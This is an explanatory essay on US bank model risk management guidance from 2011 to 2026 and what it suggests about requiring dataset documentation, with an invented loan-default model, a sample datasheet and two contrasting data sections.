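# Model Documentation Rules in US Banking as a Precedent for Dataset Documentation

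## Bank models, supervisory guidance and dataset documentation

Model risk management is how a bank finds where its mathematical models are wrong, or where its staff misuse them, before the mistakes cost money. From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US text on the subject was the Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued together. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for records detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model can understand how it operates, what it assumes and where its limits lie. It also calls for banks to assess the quality and relevance of the data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies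 replaced it with a shorter text, as the FDIC announced in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

People who write about AI governance cite this regime as a precedent for requiring dataset documentation, meaning a written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains, how its makers processed it, and what it should and should not be used for. The comparison is appealing because banks had money, staff and a strong reason to care whether their models worked, and examiners came to check. But fifteen years of documentation do not by themselves show that banks understood their models any better, and the work may mainly have produced files for examiners.

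### A model that predicts default

The 2011 guidance defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The current definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A statistical model of loan default should count under either definition.

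A bank that lends to households wants to know how likely each applicant is to stop paying, and it estimates this from people who borrowed earlier. A common tool is logistic regression, a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a probability. Take an invented version with two facts. Let D be the percentage of the applicant's income that already goes on debt, and M the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. Then:

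z = −4 + 0.05 × D + 0.8 × M

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with D = 20 and no missed payments has z = −3, which gives a default probability of about 5%. With D = 40 and one missed payment, z is −1.2 and the probability is about 23%. If the bank expects to lose half of a $10,000 loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss is roughly $240 for the safer applicant and $1,160 for the riskier one. The bank can use these estimates to set the interest rate or refuse the loan.

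A computer program picks the numbers −4, 0.05 and 0.8 to fit a file of past loans, the development data, in which the bank already knows who defaulted. Oddities in that file therefore affect the formula. Suppose a credit bureau had no payment history for some people and a programmer stored the gap as a zero. The riskier applicant, with one missed payment recorded as none, would score 12% instead of 23%, and the output would not show the error. In the development data, the same zeros would mix people with bad histories among people with clean ones, which would tend to shrink the 0.8.

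Other facts about the file matter just as much. It probably covers only applicants whom the bank accepted. Its makers may have counted a loan as defaulted after 30 days without payment, or after 90. It may come only from good years, and the Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that data from benign periods may not reflect stressed conditions. A reader cannot work out any of this from the formula, so someone has to have written it down.

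Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A formula for predicting loan defaults may contain errors, or a manager may apply a good formula for personal loans to small businesses. Banks guard against both problems through validation, a review of whether the model works as intended and where it fails, normally done by people who did not build it. The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough standing to get the model changed. Validation and effective challenge are harder with a vendor model, which the bank buys from an outside firm. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies acknowledge in the 2026 text that a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method.

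### The agencies, and guidance that does not bind

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises both the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises insured state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. A large banking group often has more than one supervisor, for example the OCC for its national bank and the Federal Reserve for the parent company.

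The 2011 text was guidance, which describes what an agency expects or regards as good practice but creates no legal obligations. These agencies also issue regulations, which banks are legally required to follow.

How far examiners respected the difference was contentious. In September 2018 the agencies stated that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance. Two months later bank representatives petitioned them to turn the statement into a regulation, partly because it was unclear which kinds of criticism it covered. The Federal Reserve did so in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), and the OCC (2021) adopted a parallel rule. In developing the rules, the agencies accepted that examiners also could not cite a "violation" of guidance in matters requiring attention (MRAs), the written demands for correction that they send to banks. The agencies refused to confine MRAs to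 breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices, because they wanted to catch weak practices before they reached that point. They also kept the right to cite guidance as an example of sound conduct.

So from 2021 an examiner could not fault a bank simply for failing to comply with the 2011 guidance. The examiner could still write that poor validation of the default model endangered the bank, and could cite the guidance as a description of good validation. Many bank employees probably noticed little difference in practice. Two public-interest groups had the opposite worry, and one argued that the rule would signal to banks that they had more room to ignore guidance.

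### From an examination to a public order

Examiners issue an MRA when they review part of a bank and find a problem they judge serious enough to raise in writing with its board and management. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention, and both are confidential. It standardised them in 2008, according to *A Peek behind the Curtain of Bank Supervision* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

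OCC examiners write an MRA in five parts: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2014) already used this format. In an imaginary MRA for the default model, the concern might be that the bank approves loans with a model that nobody has tested on borrowers from a recession. The cause is that the validation team has no access to older loan files. The consequence is that losses in a downturn could far exceed what the bank has set aside. The corrective action the examiners expect is a test on older data. In its commitment, management sets a date and names the person responsible.

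The bank then makes its repairs, and the examiners decide whether to close the matter. *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, looked at findings from reviews that covered several large banks at once. Most of those findings stayed open for several months after the banks submitted evidence of their repairs.

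If a bank does not correct an MRA, the OCC can escalate. *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (OCC, 2026) describes the usual path. The OCC may first seek a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that it typically does not publish. The more severe step is a cease-and-desist order, which is generally public and is called a consent order when the bank's board agrees to it. A federal court can enforce the order, a breach can bring fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for putting the bank into receivership. The OCC can skip steps when it sees the need.

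Outsiders therefore see the orders but very little of the supervision behind them. The OCC did not publish even its internal manual on MRAs until August 2026, when it released a new version (OCC, 2026).

The bar for an MRA has also risen, and this bears on how much force ever stood behind documentation. In 2014 the OCC aimed MRAs at "deficient" practices, and in the OCC's *PPM 5310-3* (2023) that word still took in departures from sound governance. A badly documented model could plausibly qualify. The new test comes from a regulation, the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November, as the law firm Orrick noted in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Unless a bank has actually broken a banking law, examiners must now show two things:

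- The practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
- It has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

Examiners may offer a "supervisory observation" for lesser weaknesses. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the manual for examiners, does not allow them to ask for a plan in response or track what the bank does about it. Missing notes on the default model would probably lead to an observation if the model covered a small portfolio. If it governed most of the bank's lending, a matter requiring attention (MRA) might still be possible.

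The Federal Reserve did not join that regulation but took a similar approach through internal instructions. In April, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff to reserve safety-and-soundness MRAs for deficiencies that had "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's financial condition or had already caused such harm. They also told them not to give excessive attention to documentation that poses no material risk. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) had announced a review of every outstanding safety-and-soundness MRA to correct supervision that had "drifted into procedural compliance".

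Some commenters on the OCC and FDIC's proposal objected that weak policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. That experience is largely confidential, so the reply is at least as hard for outsiders to check as the objection.

### Datasheets and dataset cards

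*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern, Vecchione and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal for documenting data in machine learning. The idea comes from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset consists of answers to standard questions in seven groups. The table paraphrases some of the questions and gives invented answers for the loan file behind the default model.

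| Group | Typical questions | Possible answer for the loan file |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, and for what purpose? | The retail credit team, to estimate default on personal loans |
| Composition | What does each record represent? Is anything missing? | One loan; 6% of borrowers have no payment history, stored as zero |
| Collection | How, and over what period, did the makers acquire the data? | Monthly extracts from the loan ledger, 2012 to 2019 |
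| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the makers change? Did they save the raw data? | "Default" means 90 days late; the team saved the raw extracts |
| Uses | What tasks does the data suit, and what should nobody use it for? | Personal loans; unsuitable for small businesses |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and on what terms? | Bank staff only, under the credit bureau's licence |
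| Maintenance | Who looks after the data? Will they update it? | The credit data team, every January |

"Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, poses questions whose answers help people decide whether a dataset fits their task. The questions are also supposed to help the dataset's creators by making them reflect on what they did, which is why the paper warns against automating the process. A datasheet might therefore be useful even if nobody else reads it. For example, an analyst who has to write down how the file stores missing payment histories may notice that they are stored as zeros and fix them.

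A dataset card is shorter and is kept closer to the data. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, displays the card on the dataset's own page. The card begins with structured fields, such as licence, language and size, which feed the site's search filters. Free text follows under suggested headings for sources, labelling, known biases and unsuitable uses, though an uploader can leave most of the card blank.

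Many people write little documentation for their datasets, and there are two common explanations. The first is labour. Documentation takes hours of skilled work, often from the people who know the data best, but employers seldom budget for those hours and the work seldom helps anyone's career. The second is poor integration. People document data outside the tools and steps of their ordinary work, so they write late and from memory, and the text goes out of date as the data change. Money would help with the labour problem but might do nothing for the integration problem.

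### Why documents can multiply without informing anyone

A less innocent possibility is that an organisation produces plenty of documents and learns nothing from them. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation of how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then protect their daily work from those structures, a separation they called decoupling.

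Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to regulation. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without spelling out what compliance required, it constrained procedures more than results, and enforcement was weak. Employers created structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies, that displayed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman later argued that judges come to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, so the regulated organisations end up shaping what the law means. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges' deference to such structures grew over time.

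The 2011 guidance matches much of that description. It set out principles, left banks to decide how to satisfy them, and focused on process. The fit is doubtful on enforcement, because examiners returned regularly and could issue matters requiring attention (MRAs).

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can rarely judge the work of a hospital or a university directly, so they check the system of controls around it. The organisation learns to leave a trail that auditors can follow, and the audit becomes a ritual that gives comfort. Power describes two bad outcomes. One is decoupling, where the audit loses its connection to the work. In a bank, this would be a validator who checks only that every heading in a template has text beneath it. The other is colonisation, where the demands of the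 audit take over the work, as they would if a modeller picked a worse method because it was easier to document.

US law often reduces a firm's liability if the firm has an internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that this gives firms an incentive to adopt cosmetic programmes, which cost less than effective ones and are hard for courts and regulators to tell apart from them. She found little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct, and predicted both too little deterrence and a lot of spending on structures that do not work. Her argument depends on what the observer can detect. An examiner can tell good model documentation from bad by rerunning the default model on fresh data, but not by only checking that a report exists.

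Formal structures can begin as show and still come to affect practice. An office that a firm sets up for show still hires people, and some of them take the job seriously and find allies. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Measures that made particular people responsible for diversity preceded the broadest gains for women and Black employees in management, while diversity training had little effect. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, watched a new principal at a city elementary school enforce accountability rules that teachers had until then been able to ignore. Practice came to match the rules, but the change caused considerable turmoil. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied firms that had promised to police their own environmental compliance,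 and found more follow-through where regulators watched closely.

These studies come from other fields, and none was a controlled experiment. Still, they suggest that it may matter whether a bank had a responsible person with authority and an inspector who kept coming back. They also imply that dates matter, since a bank could have started validating models for show in 2012 and been doing it in earnest by 2018.

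### Five tests of substance

A compliance artifact is a document that satisfies a requirement without informing anyone's understanding or decisions. An observer can't see intentions in a file, and so needs checkable signs to tell such a document from a useful one.

1. Is the document specific to its object? A paragraph on "robust data quality procedures" would fit any loan file in the country. A note that 6% of borrowers have no payment history, stored as zero, fits one.
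2. Can an outsider reconstruct the work from it? A competent stranger with the document and the data should be able to refit the default model and land close to −4, 0.05 and 0.8.
3. Does someone keep it current? If the bank changed its definition of default last year, the document should reflect the change.
4. Does someone other than its author read it? Questions from a validator are good evidence. A signature on a cover page is weak evidence, because people sign things they have not read.
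5. Has it ever changed a decision? The bank might have delayed a model, restricted its use, corrected the data or turned down a vendor because of what somebody read.

A document can be specific, complete and up to date and still be an artifact if nobody reads it. It may not need readers if Gebru and colleagues are right that authors learn from writing, but then the author should have changed something as a result. A changed decision is the most convincing sign that a document was useful, and the hardest to observe. Banks do not publish their arguments about models, and a good document may change nothing if it confirms that a model is sound.

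## What the guidance told banks to write down, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks for model documentation that people unfamiliar with the model could follow and that developers kept up to date. They also suggested judging whether validators had any influence by looking for actual cases where a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. In their 2026 guidance, the agencies dropped both requests about documentation but kept the idea that people who challenge a model need enough standing to get it changed.

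OCC Bulletin 2000-16, the May 2000 predecessor to the 2011 guidance, concentrated on validation. The 2011 guidance also covered model development, use and governance. Other earlier advice was in separate documents, including a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring and a 2009 Federal Reserve letter on market risk.

The capital rules also set explicit, binding validation requirements for banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A thorough file on one of those models may therefore result more from regulation than from guidance.

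### Documents a stranger could follow

The 2011 guidance is 21 pages long. Its section on documentation is three paragraphs on the last page, and other requests for records are scattered through the rest. The central standard is that "parties unfamiliar with a model" should be able to understand it from the documentation, but the Federal Reserve and the OCC did not describe who those parties were. A new colleague with a doctorate in statistics would need a very different document from a branch manager. Understanding a model is also easier than reconstructing it, since someone could understand that the default model relies on debt and missed payments without being able to refit it.

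The agencies said the documents would let operations continue without interruption, help banks track recommendations and what became of them, and make compliance with policy visible. They expected the documents to serve developers, users, control and compliance units, and supervisors. So banks had to write a file that a colleague could learn from and an examiner would accept, and the agencies gave no advice for cases where those two readers want different things.

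The agencies wanted banks to rigorously assess the quality and relevance of their data, with appropriate documentation. Developers should be able to show that the data suited the model and the method. If a bank used a proxy, a stand-in for something it could not measure, it should identify, justify and document the proxy. For example, an applicant's stated income might be a proxy for verified income. If the data did not represent the bank's portfolio, staff should track and analyse the difference so that users knew about possible limitations. The agencies thought this especially important for data from outside firms and for new products.

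Under the guidance, the checks should continue after development. Validators should ask whether the development data reasonably represented the bank's portfolio or market conditions. Banks should monitor inputs to confirm that they remain accurate and complete, and internal auditors should evaluate the reliability of the data.

The guidance treats data only as an input to a particular model. The agencies did not ask banks to keep a record of the dataset itself, covering who collected it, on what terms, and who else may use it. A bank that used one loan file in four models could describe the file differently for each and still follow the guidance.

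The model inventory, the bank's central list, was meant to include models in use, in development and recently retired. For each model, the agencies suggested recording its purpose, restrictions on its use, the type and source of its inputs, whether it was working properly and the date of its last update. They also wanted the names of the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validation. An entry for the default model might read: "Personal loans only. Inputs from the loan ledger and a credit bureau. Last updated March 2020. Next validation March 2021."

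Validation reports were to state which aspects of the model the validators had reviewed, where it might fail under various economic conditions, and whether it needed adjustments or other controls. The agencies wanted each report to open with a clear summary that included the model's purpose, major limitations and key assumptions.

The guidance also asked banks to document overrides, the cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. A high rate of overrides often means that the model needs revision. If a bank had too little data to validate a model before using it, the bank was also asked to write that down and tell users and senior management.

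The agencies said that a bank using a vendor's model should require evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations. The bank should also obtain information about the data used to develop the model and assess how well those data represented its situation. The agencies accepted that a bank might not see all the code and could then rely more on tests, such as varying the inputs or comparing the outputs with another model's. They made no similar allowance for missing information about the development data.

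### "Time and effort"

The Federal Reserve and the OCC acknowledged that documentation "takes time and effort" and that people who already understand a model from building or using it may see little point in writing it down. They therefore wanted banks to reward documentation that was "effective and complete".

The diagnosis is sound, because the developer does the writing but most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the validator, the developer's replacement, and the manager who wants to use the model for a different product. The developer already knows that a zero in the payment column sometimes means "no history", and gains little by writing it down.

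The remedy is much vaguer. The agencies did not say whether the incentive should be money, promotion, protected hours or something else, or who would judge whether a document was effective. They were more concrete about validation, where they suggested tying pay practices and performance evaluations directly to the quality of the work and to how critical and unbiased the review was. The wording on documentation left room for very different incentives. One bank could have asked validators to rate each developer's file for clarity and counted the rating in annual reviews. Another could have rewarded developers for filing on time, which mainly encourages them to submit a file regardless of its quality.

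The same passage also bears on the integration problem. The agencies wrote that developers should be responsible for documentation *during* model development, and should keep it current as the model and its surroundings change. They thought electronic documentation and better information systems could help keep records timely and accessible. These are sensible measures against people writing documentation late and from memory, but they again leave the hard part, changing how a modelling team works, to the bank.

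Another phrase in the guidance may have encouraged banks to favor length over clarity. The agencies said that the quality of validation could be judged from "the extent and clarity of documentation", from the issues that objective people found and from what management did about them. An outsider can see at a glance how long a file is but needs hours to judge whether it is clear, so a cautious bank might reasonably decide that a longer file was safer.

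### One data section, written twice

The following example is illustrative, and the bank, the wording and the figures are all invented. It concerns the data behind the default model described earlier, which uses D, the share of income that goes on debt, and M, the number of missed payments. Here is a version of the data section that consists of stock phrases:

> The team drew the development data from approved source systems and applied robust quality controls. It judged the data relevant to the bank's portfolio and representative of it. It treated missing values in line with policy and justified all proxies. External data met the bank's standards. The team considered potential limitations and found no material ones.

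This paragraph covers every heading in the 2011 guidance's passage on development data: quality, relevance, representativeness, proxies, external data and limitations. It would pass a check against a list of those headings, but a reader would learn nothing about the loans, and the same paragraph could go into any other credit model's file unchanged.

A version written for a stranger might look like this:

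- **Source.** The file holds 48,000 personal loans that the bank made through its branches between January 2012 and December 2017. Monthly extracts from the loan ledger follow each loan for 24 months.
- **Default.** A loan counts as a default if a payment was 90 days late at any time in those 24 months. On this definition 3,120 loans (6.5%) defaulted.
- **Missing histories.** The credit bureau had no payment history for 2,880 borrowers (6%). Our extract program stored the blank as zero missed payments. These borrowers defaulted at a rate of 10%, against 5% for the 36,000 borrowers who really had missed none. The raw extracts still show the blanks.
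- **Proxy for income.** The bank did not check incomes before 2014. For the 14,000 loans from 2012 and 2013, D relies on the income that applicants stated. In 1,500 later loans where we have both figures, stated income was typically 8% higher than checked income.
- **People outside the data.** The bank turned down 35% of applicants in these years, and we do not know how they would have repaid. There was no recession. About 40% of applications now come online, and the file contains none of those.
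- **Bureau data.** M comes from the credit bureau, which does not disclose how it matches records to people. Each January we compare 500 of its records with our own ledger.
- **Restrictions.** Until we refit the model, an underwriter should decide on applicants who have no payment history. Do not use the model for small businesses.

The note on missing histories concerns 2,880 borrowers whose blanks appear in the file as zero missed payments, alongside 36,000 real zeros. Of these 38,880 borrowers, 2,088 defaulted, a rate of 5.4%. If the borrowers with blanks otherwise resemble the rest, the model will give them roughly that rate and predict about 155 defaults, when 288 actually occurred. At $5,000 lost per default, the bank would underestimate its losses on this group by about $670,000. The stock version, even if accurate, said only that the team treated missing values in line with policy.

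The income note matters less. If an applicant overstates income by 8%, a true D of 40 appears as 37, and with one missed payment the estimated probability of default falls from 23% to 21%. A reader may well accept that difference, but can make that decision only because someone measured the overstatement.

The second version should satisfy the standard in the 2011 guidance as far as the data are concerned. To refit the model, a stranger would also need the raw extracts and the code. Someone can write the stock paragraph in ten minutes, but the second version could easily take several days because the writer has to go back to old extracts, count blanks and compare incomes.

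Documentation also gives examiners a list of faults, which may deter developers more than the hours it takes to write. A developer who writes that the extract program turned blanks into zeros is admitting an error or exposing a colleague's. The agencies recommended incentives for "effective and complete" documents but did not discuss what happens to people whose complete documents make the bank look bad.

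### A rule that could not bind

The 2011 guidance created no legal obligations, but it was a "rule" for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule, before it takes effect, to both Houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the GAO whether the Act covered the Federal Reserve's letter containing the guidance.

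The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), an opinion dated 22 October, concluded that the Congressional Review Act covered Federal Reserve supervisory letters. The Act covers agency statements that have future effect and that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The Federal Reserve argued that its letters are not binding and only make its views transparent. The GAO replied that this did not matter because the legislative history shows that Congress meant the Act to cover guidance documents too.

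Rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure are exempt, provided they do not substantially affect outsiders. The GAO decided that the guidance did substantially affect them, because it set out actions for banks to consider in core activities such as lending and setting capital, and so could lead banks to change their internal operations.

The Federal Reserve had never sent the guidance to Congress, which in principle it had to do before the guidance could take effect. Banks had by then been following it for eight years. In practice, an opinion of this kind mainly gives Congress a chance to vote to overturn the rule. Brannon and Carey (2024), in *The Congressional Review Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, explain that Congress has treated publication of such an opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Congress first overturned a different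 agency action this way in 2018. It did not overturn the model guidance, which stayed in place until the agencies replaced it.

The GAO's lawyers inferred the guidance's "substantial impact" from its text and from earlier legal decisions. They did not examine any bank's models or files, and they needed only to conclude that the guidance could encourage change. Their finding therefore does not show that the guidance changed banks.

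### From principles to questionnaires

*Model Risk Management* (2021) is the OCC's booklet for examiners on how to review a bank's models. It reprints passages of the 2011 guidance in boxes and adds much more detailed material around them. Documentation and data management each have their own heading, as do models and data from third parties. The examination procedures begin on page 53. An internal control questionnaire runs from page 84 to page 102, which makes it nearly as long as the whole 2011 guidance.

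The OCC wanted the booklet to help examiners conduct consistent examinations and identify deficient practices. It also told examiners to consider each bank's circumstances and to expect less of a bank that uses fewer and simpler models. A list can serve these reasonable aims. Someone who has to answer a specific question about missing values is more likely to check for them than someone who has read only that data are "of critical importance". Putting headings in the same order across files also helps a validator who reads thirty of them a year.

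A writer who is given a list may cover its items and leave out anything else that matters. If a bank knows that examiners will look for a discussion of proxies, it can add a "Proxies" heading to its template and require text beneath it. The stock paragraph above would meet that requirement. The template would have an obvious place for the most important fact about the default model's data, that blanks became zeros, only if the person who drafted it had seen the problem before. A questionnaire's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether the examiner checks the answers against the data.

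The booklet cannot have influenced how banks documented their models before August 2021. By then many banks probably had their own templates, perhaps based on the headings of the 2011 guidance.

The treatment of annual reviews offers better evidence that principles came to be treated as requirements. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to review each model at least once a year, to see whether it was working and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The review could simply affirm earlier work. They described a full validation at some fixed interval as generally good practice, without naming the interval. OCC Bulletin 2025-26, a clarification for community banks, later stated that the OCC's guidance did not require these banks to validate their models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, quotes the statement.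 The OCC probably would not have published this clarification unless some banks or examiners had believed that annual validation was required. If so, small banks may have been producing annual validation reports that the agencies had not meant to require.

### What the agencies cut in 2026

The 2026 bulletin withdrew both the 2011 guidance, which set out the principles, and the examiners' booklet, which contained the detailed questions based on them. The replacement, a joint text from the three agencies, is attached to the Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is 12 pages long and much looser in tone, mostly describing what "sound practice" involves, whereas the 2011 text repeatedly told banks what they "should" do.

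| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for documents | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Incentives to write | Banks should provide them | No mention |
| Updating documents | Developers should keep them current | No mention |
| Data quality and relevance | Rigorous assessment, with documentation | One activity that testing "may include" |
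| Proxies | Identify, justify and document | No mention |
| Unrepresentative data | Track and analyse, so that users know the limits | No direct mention; monitoring considers changes in "data relevance" |
| Choice of data | Documented evidence for all model choices, including data | Assess and document "data selection" during validation |
| Inventory | Suggested list of contents, including sources of inputs | Enough information to understand model risks |
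| Validation reports | Scope, deficiencies and a clear summary | No description of the report |
| Vendor's development data | Obtain information and assess how representative it is | Develop an understanding of it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |

The documentation section now has two sentences. In the first, the agencies state that adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management. In 2011 they had written that without it, risk management "will be ineffective". The second gives examples of its uses, which are mostly administrative: continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and managing repairs to models. The agencies no longer mention readers who need to understand an unfamiliar model, or acknowledge that writing documentation takes time.

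The clause on data selection is the strongest documentation provision that remains. Under the heading of conceptual soundness, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that validation includes assessing and documenting key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and data selection. A validator who takes this seriously would still want to know why the loan file stops in 2017 and leaves out online applicants. But the clause is in the part on validation, and the agencies no longer assign documentation to developers while they build the model. If validators end up reconstructing the choices afterwards, the integration problem gets worse.

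Sound practice for banks still includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and documenting any adjustments the bank makes. The agencies do not explain how a bank should understand data that the vendor withholds.

How much the cuts matter is debatable. In 2011 the agencies warned that the people who know a model best may not see the point of documenting it. The new text refers in general terms to supervisory experience and industry feedback, but gives no reason to think this problem has gone away. Despite that warning, a defender of the new text could argue that a bank that understands its models will write down what it needs, because effective challenge and validation both survive and neither is possible without a decent record of the data. Listing the contents of an inventory or a report may also have encouraged form-filling, which the 2011 guidance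 was never meant to produce.

The scope has narrowed too. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, either because they use many complex models or because they do business that is unusual for a community bank. Model risk now means the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas in 2011 it also included damage to a bank's reputation. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model and monitor whether it becomes more important.

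The agencies state, in line with the 2021 rules on guidance, that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from insufficient management of model risk. In its own letter to banks, the FDIC wrote that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The joint text omits "alone", but the footnote may make the difference slight.

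### The gap for generative AI

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. It would therefore cover many machine-learning models for credit or fraud. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to rely on their own risk management for anything outside the guidance.

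The exclusion reverses the OCC's approach in 2021, when it said that some AI might meet the definition of a model. The OCC wanted risk management to match the risk of the task the AI performed, whether or not the AI counted as a model.

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026, they did not appear to have issued it. Meanwhile, Tolomia (2026), writing in Quartz, cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mostly to find out what banks are doing and without mandating specific practices.

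On 4 November, the OCC, acting on its own, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of artificial intelligence. The agency now calls the technology super intelligence, following an executive order. According to the OCC (2026), the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. Its sixteen components include data governance and "documentation and auditability".

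Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that data governance may address the quality of data, their lineage (where they came from and how they changed) and their representativeness. It may also cover data that the system itself creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. The three agencies had removed representativeness from their guidance on ordinary models in April, and the OCC alone brought it back in November, for chatbots and agents. It did so in a weak form, since almost everything in the framework is something that a bank "may" do, and the firm stresses that the document sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

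### What the texts leave open

The 2011 guidance is good evidence that supervisors understood why documentation tends to be thin, and that they asked for more than a set of files. But none of these texts shows what banks actually wrote, whether developers received any incentives to document their models, or whether anyone unfamiliar with a model ever tried to learn about it from its documents.

It is also hard to tell how much of banks' documentation resulted from the 2011 guidance. In its conclusion, the Federal Reserve and the OCC said that many of the activities it described were already common industry practice. A bank with a careful account of its loan data in 2015 may already have had one in 2010, or may have written it because capital rules required validation. Comparing the account with the bank's earlier files would help settle this, but banks do not publish those files.

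The 2026 cuts are just as hard to interpret. The agencies published no assessment of how banks had applied the outsider test, so the cuts do not show that it had failed. Banks may still be using the test, because they wrote the 2011 standards into their own policies and templates, and the new guidance contains no instruction to remove them.

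## What examiners' records show

Examiners read confidential model files, and their own records are confidential too, but some summaries are public. Economists have analysed the text of the Federal Reserve's findings, and the Federal Reserve has described how large banks built and checked the models behind their stress tests. An international committee of supervisors has also counted how many of the biggest banks meet its standards for risk data.

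All of this evidence overrepresents failures, because examiners write a matter requiring attention (MRA) only when they find something wrong. The records can show that a weakness persisted and that banks worked on it, but not whether anyone at the bank later read the repaired file or decided anything differently because of it.

### 38,000 findings, sorted by their words

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca (2016), in *Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision*, analysed about 38,000 findings that Federal Reserve examiners sent to banks from 2009 to 2014. The findings were matters requiring attention (MRAs) and the more urgent matters requiring immediate attention. The data include no findings from the OCC or the FDIC.

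The three economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, were not free to describe individual findings in detail. They used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation to sort the findings by topic, based on descriptions of about 150 words each. The method ignores word order and identifies words that tend to appear together. If "model" often appears in the same descriptions as "validation" and "data", the method groups the three into a topic.

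It then treats every finding as a blend of topics. An imaginary finding that a bank "must validate its model of losses on property loans" might be 70% one topic and 30% another, which would add 0.7 and 0.3 to the two counts. The program does not name the topics, so the economists labelled them based on the most telling words in each. The labels are compliance and regulation, internal controls, risk modelling, loan portfolio, and capital and liquidity.

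The eight highest-ranked words for risk modelling were "model", "risk", "firm", "process", "data", "validation", "loss" and "framework". "Documentation" is not on that list or on the lists for the other four topics. The ranking favours words that set one topic apart from the rest, so if examiners complained about poor documentation in loan reviews, computer audits and model reviews alike, the word would not rank highly for any of them. The study therefore doesn't show how often examiners criticised model documentation, but it does suggest that data and validation were prominent in what they wrote about models.

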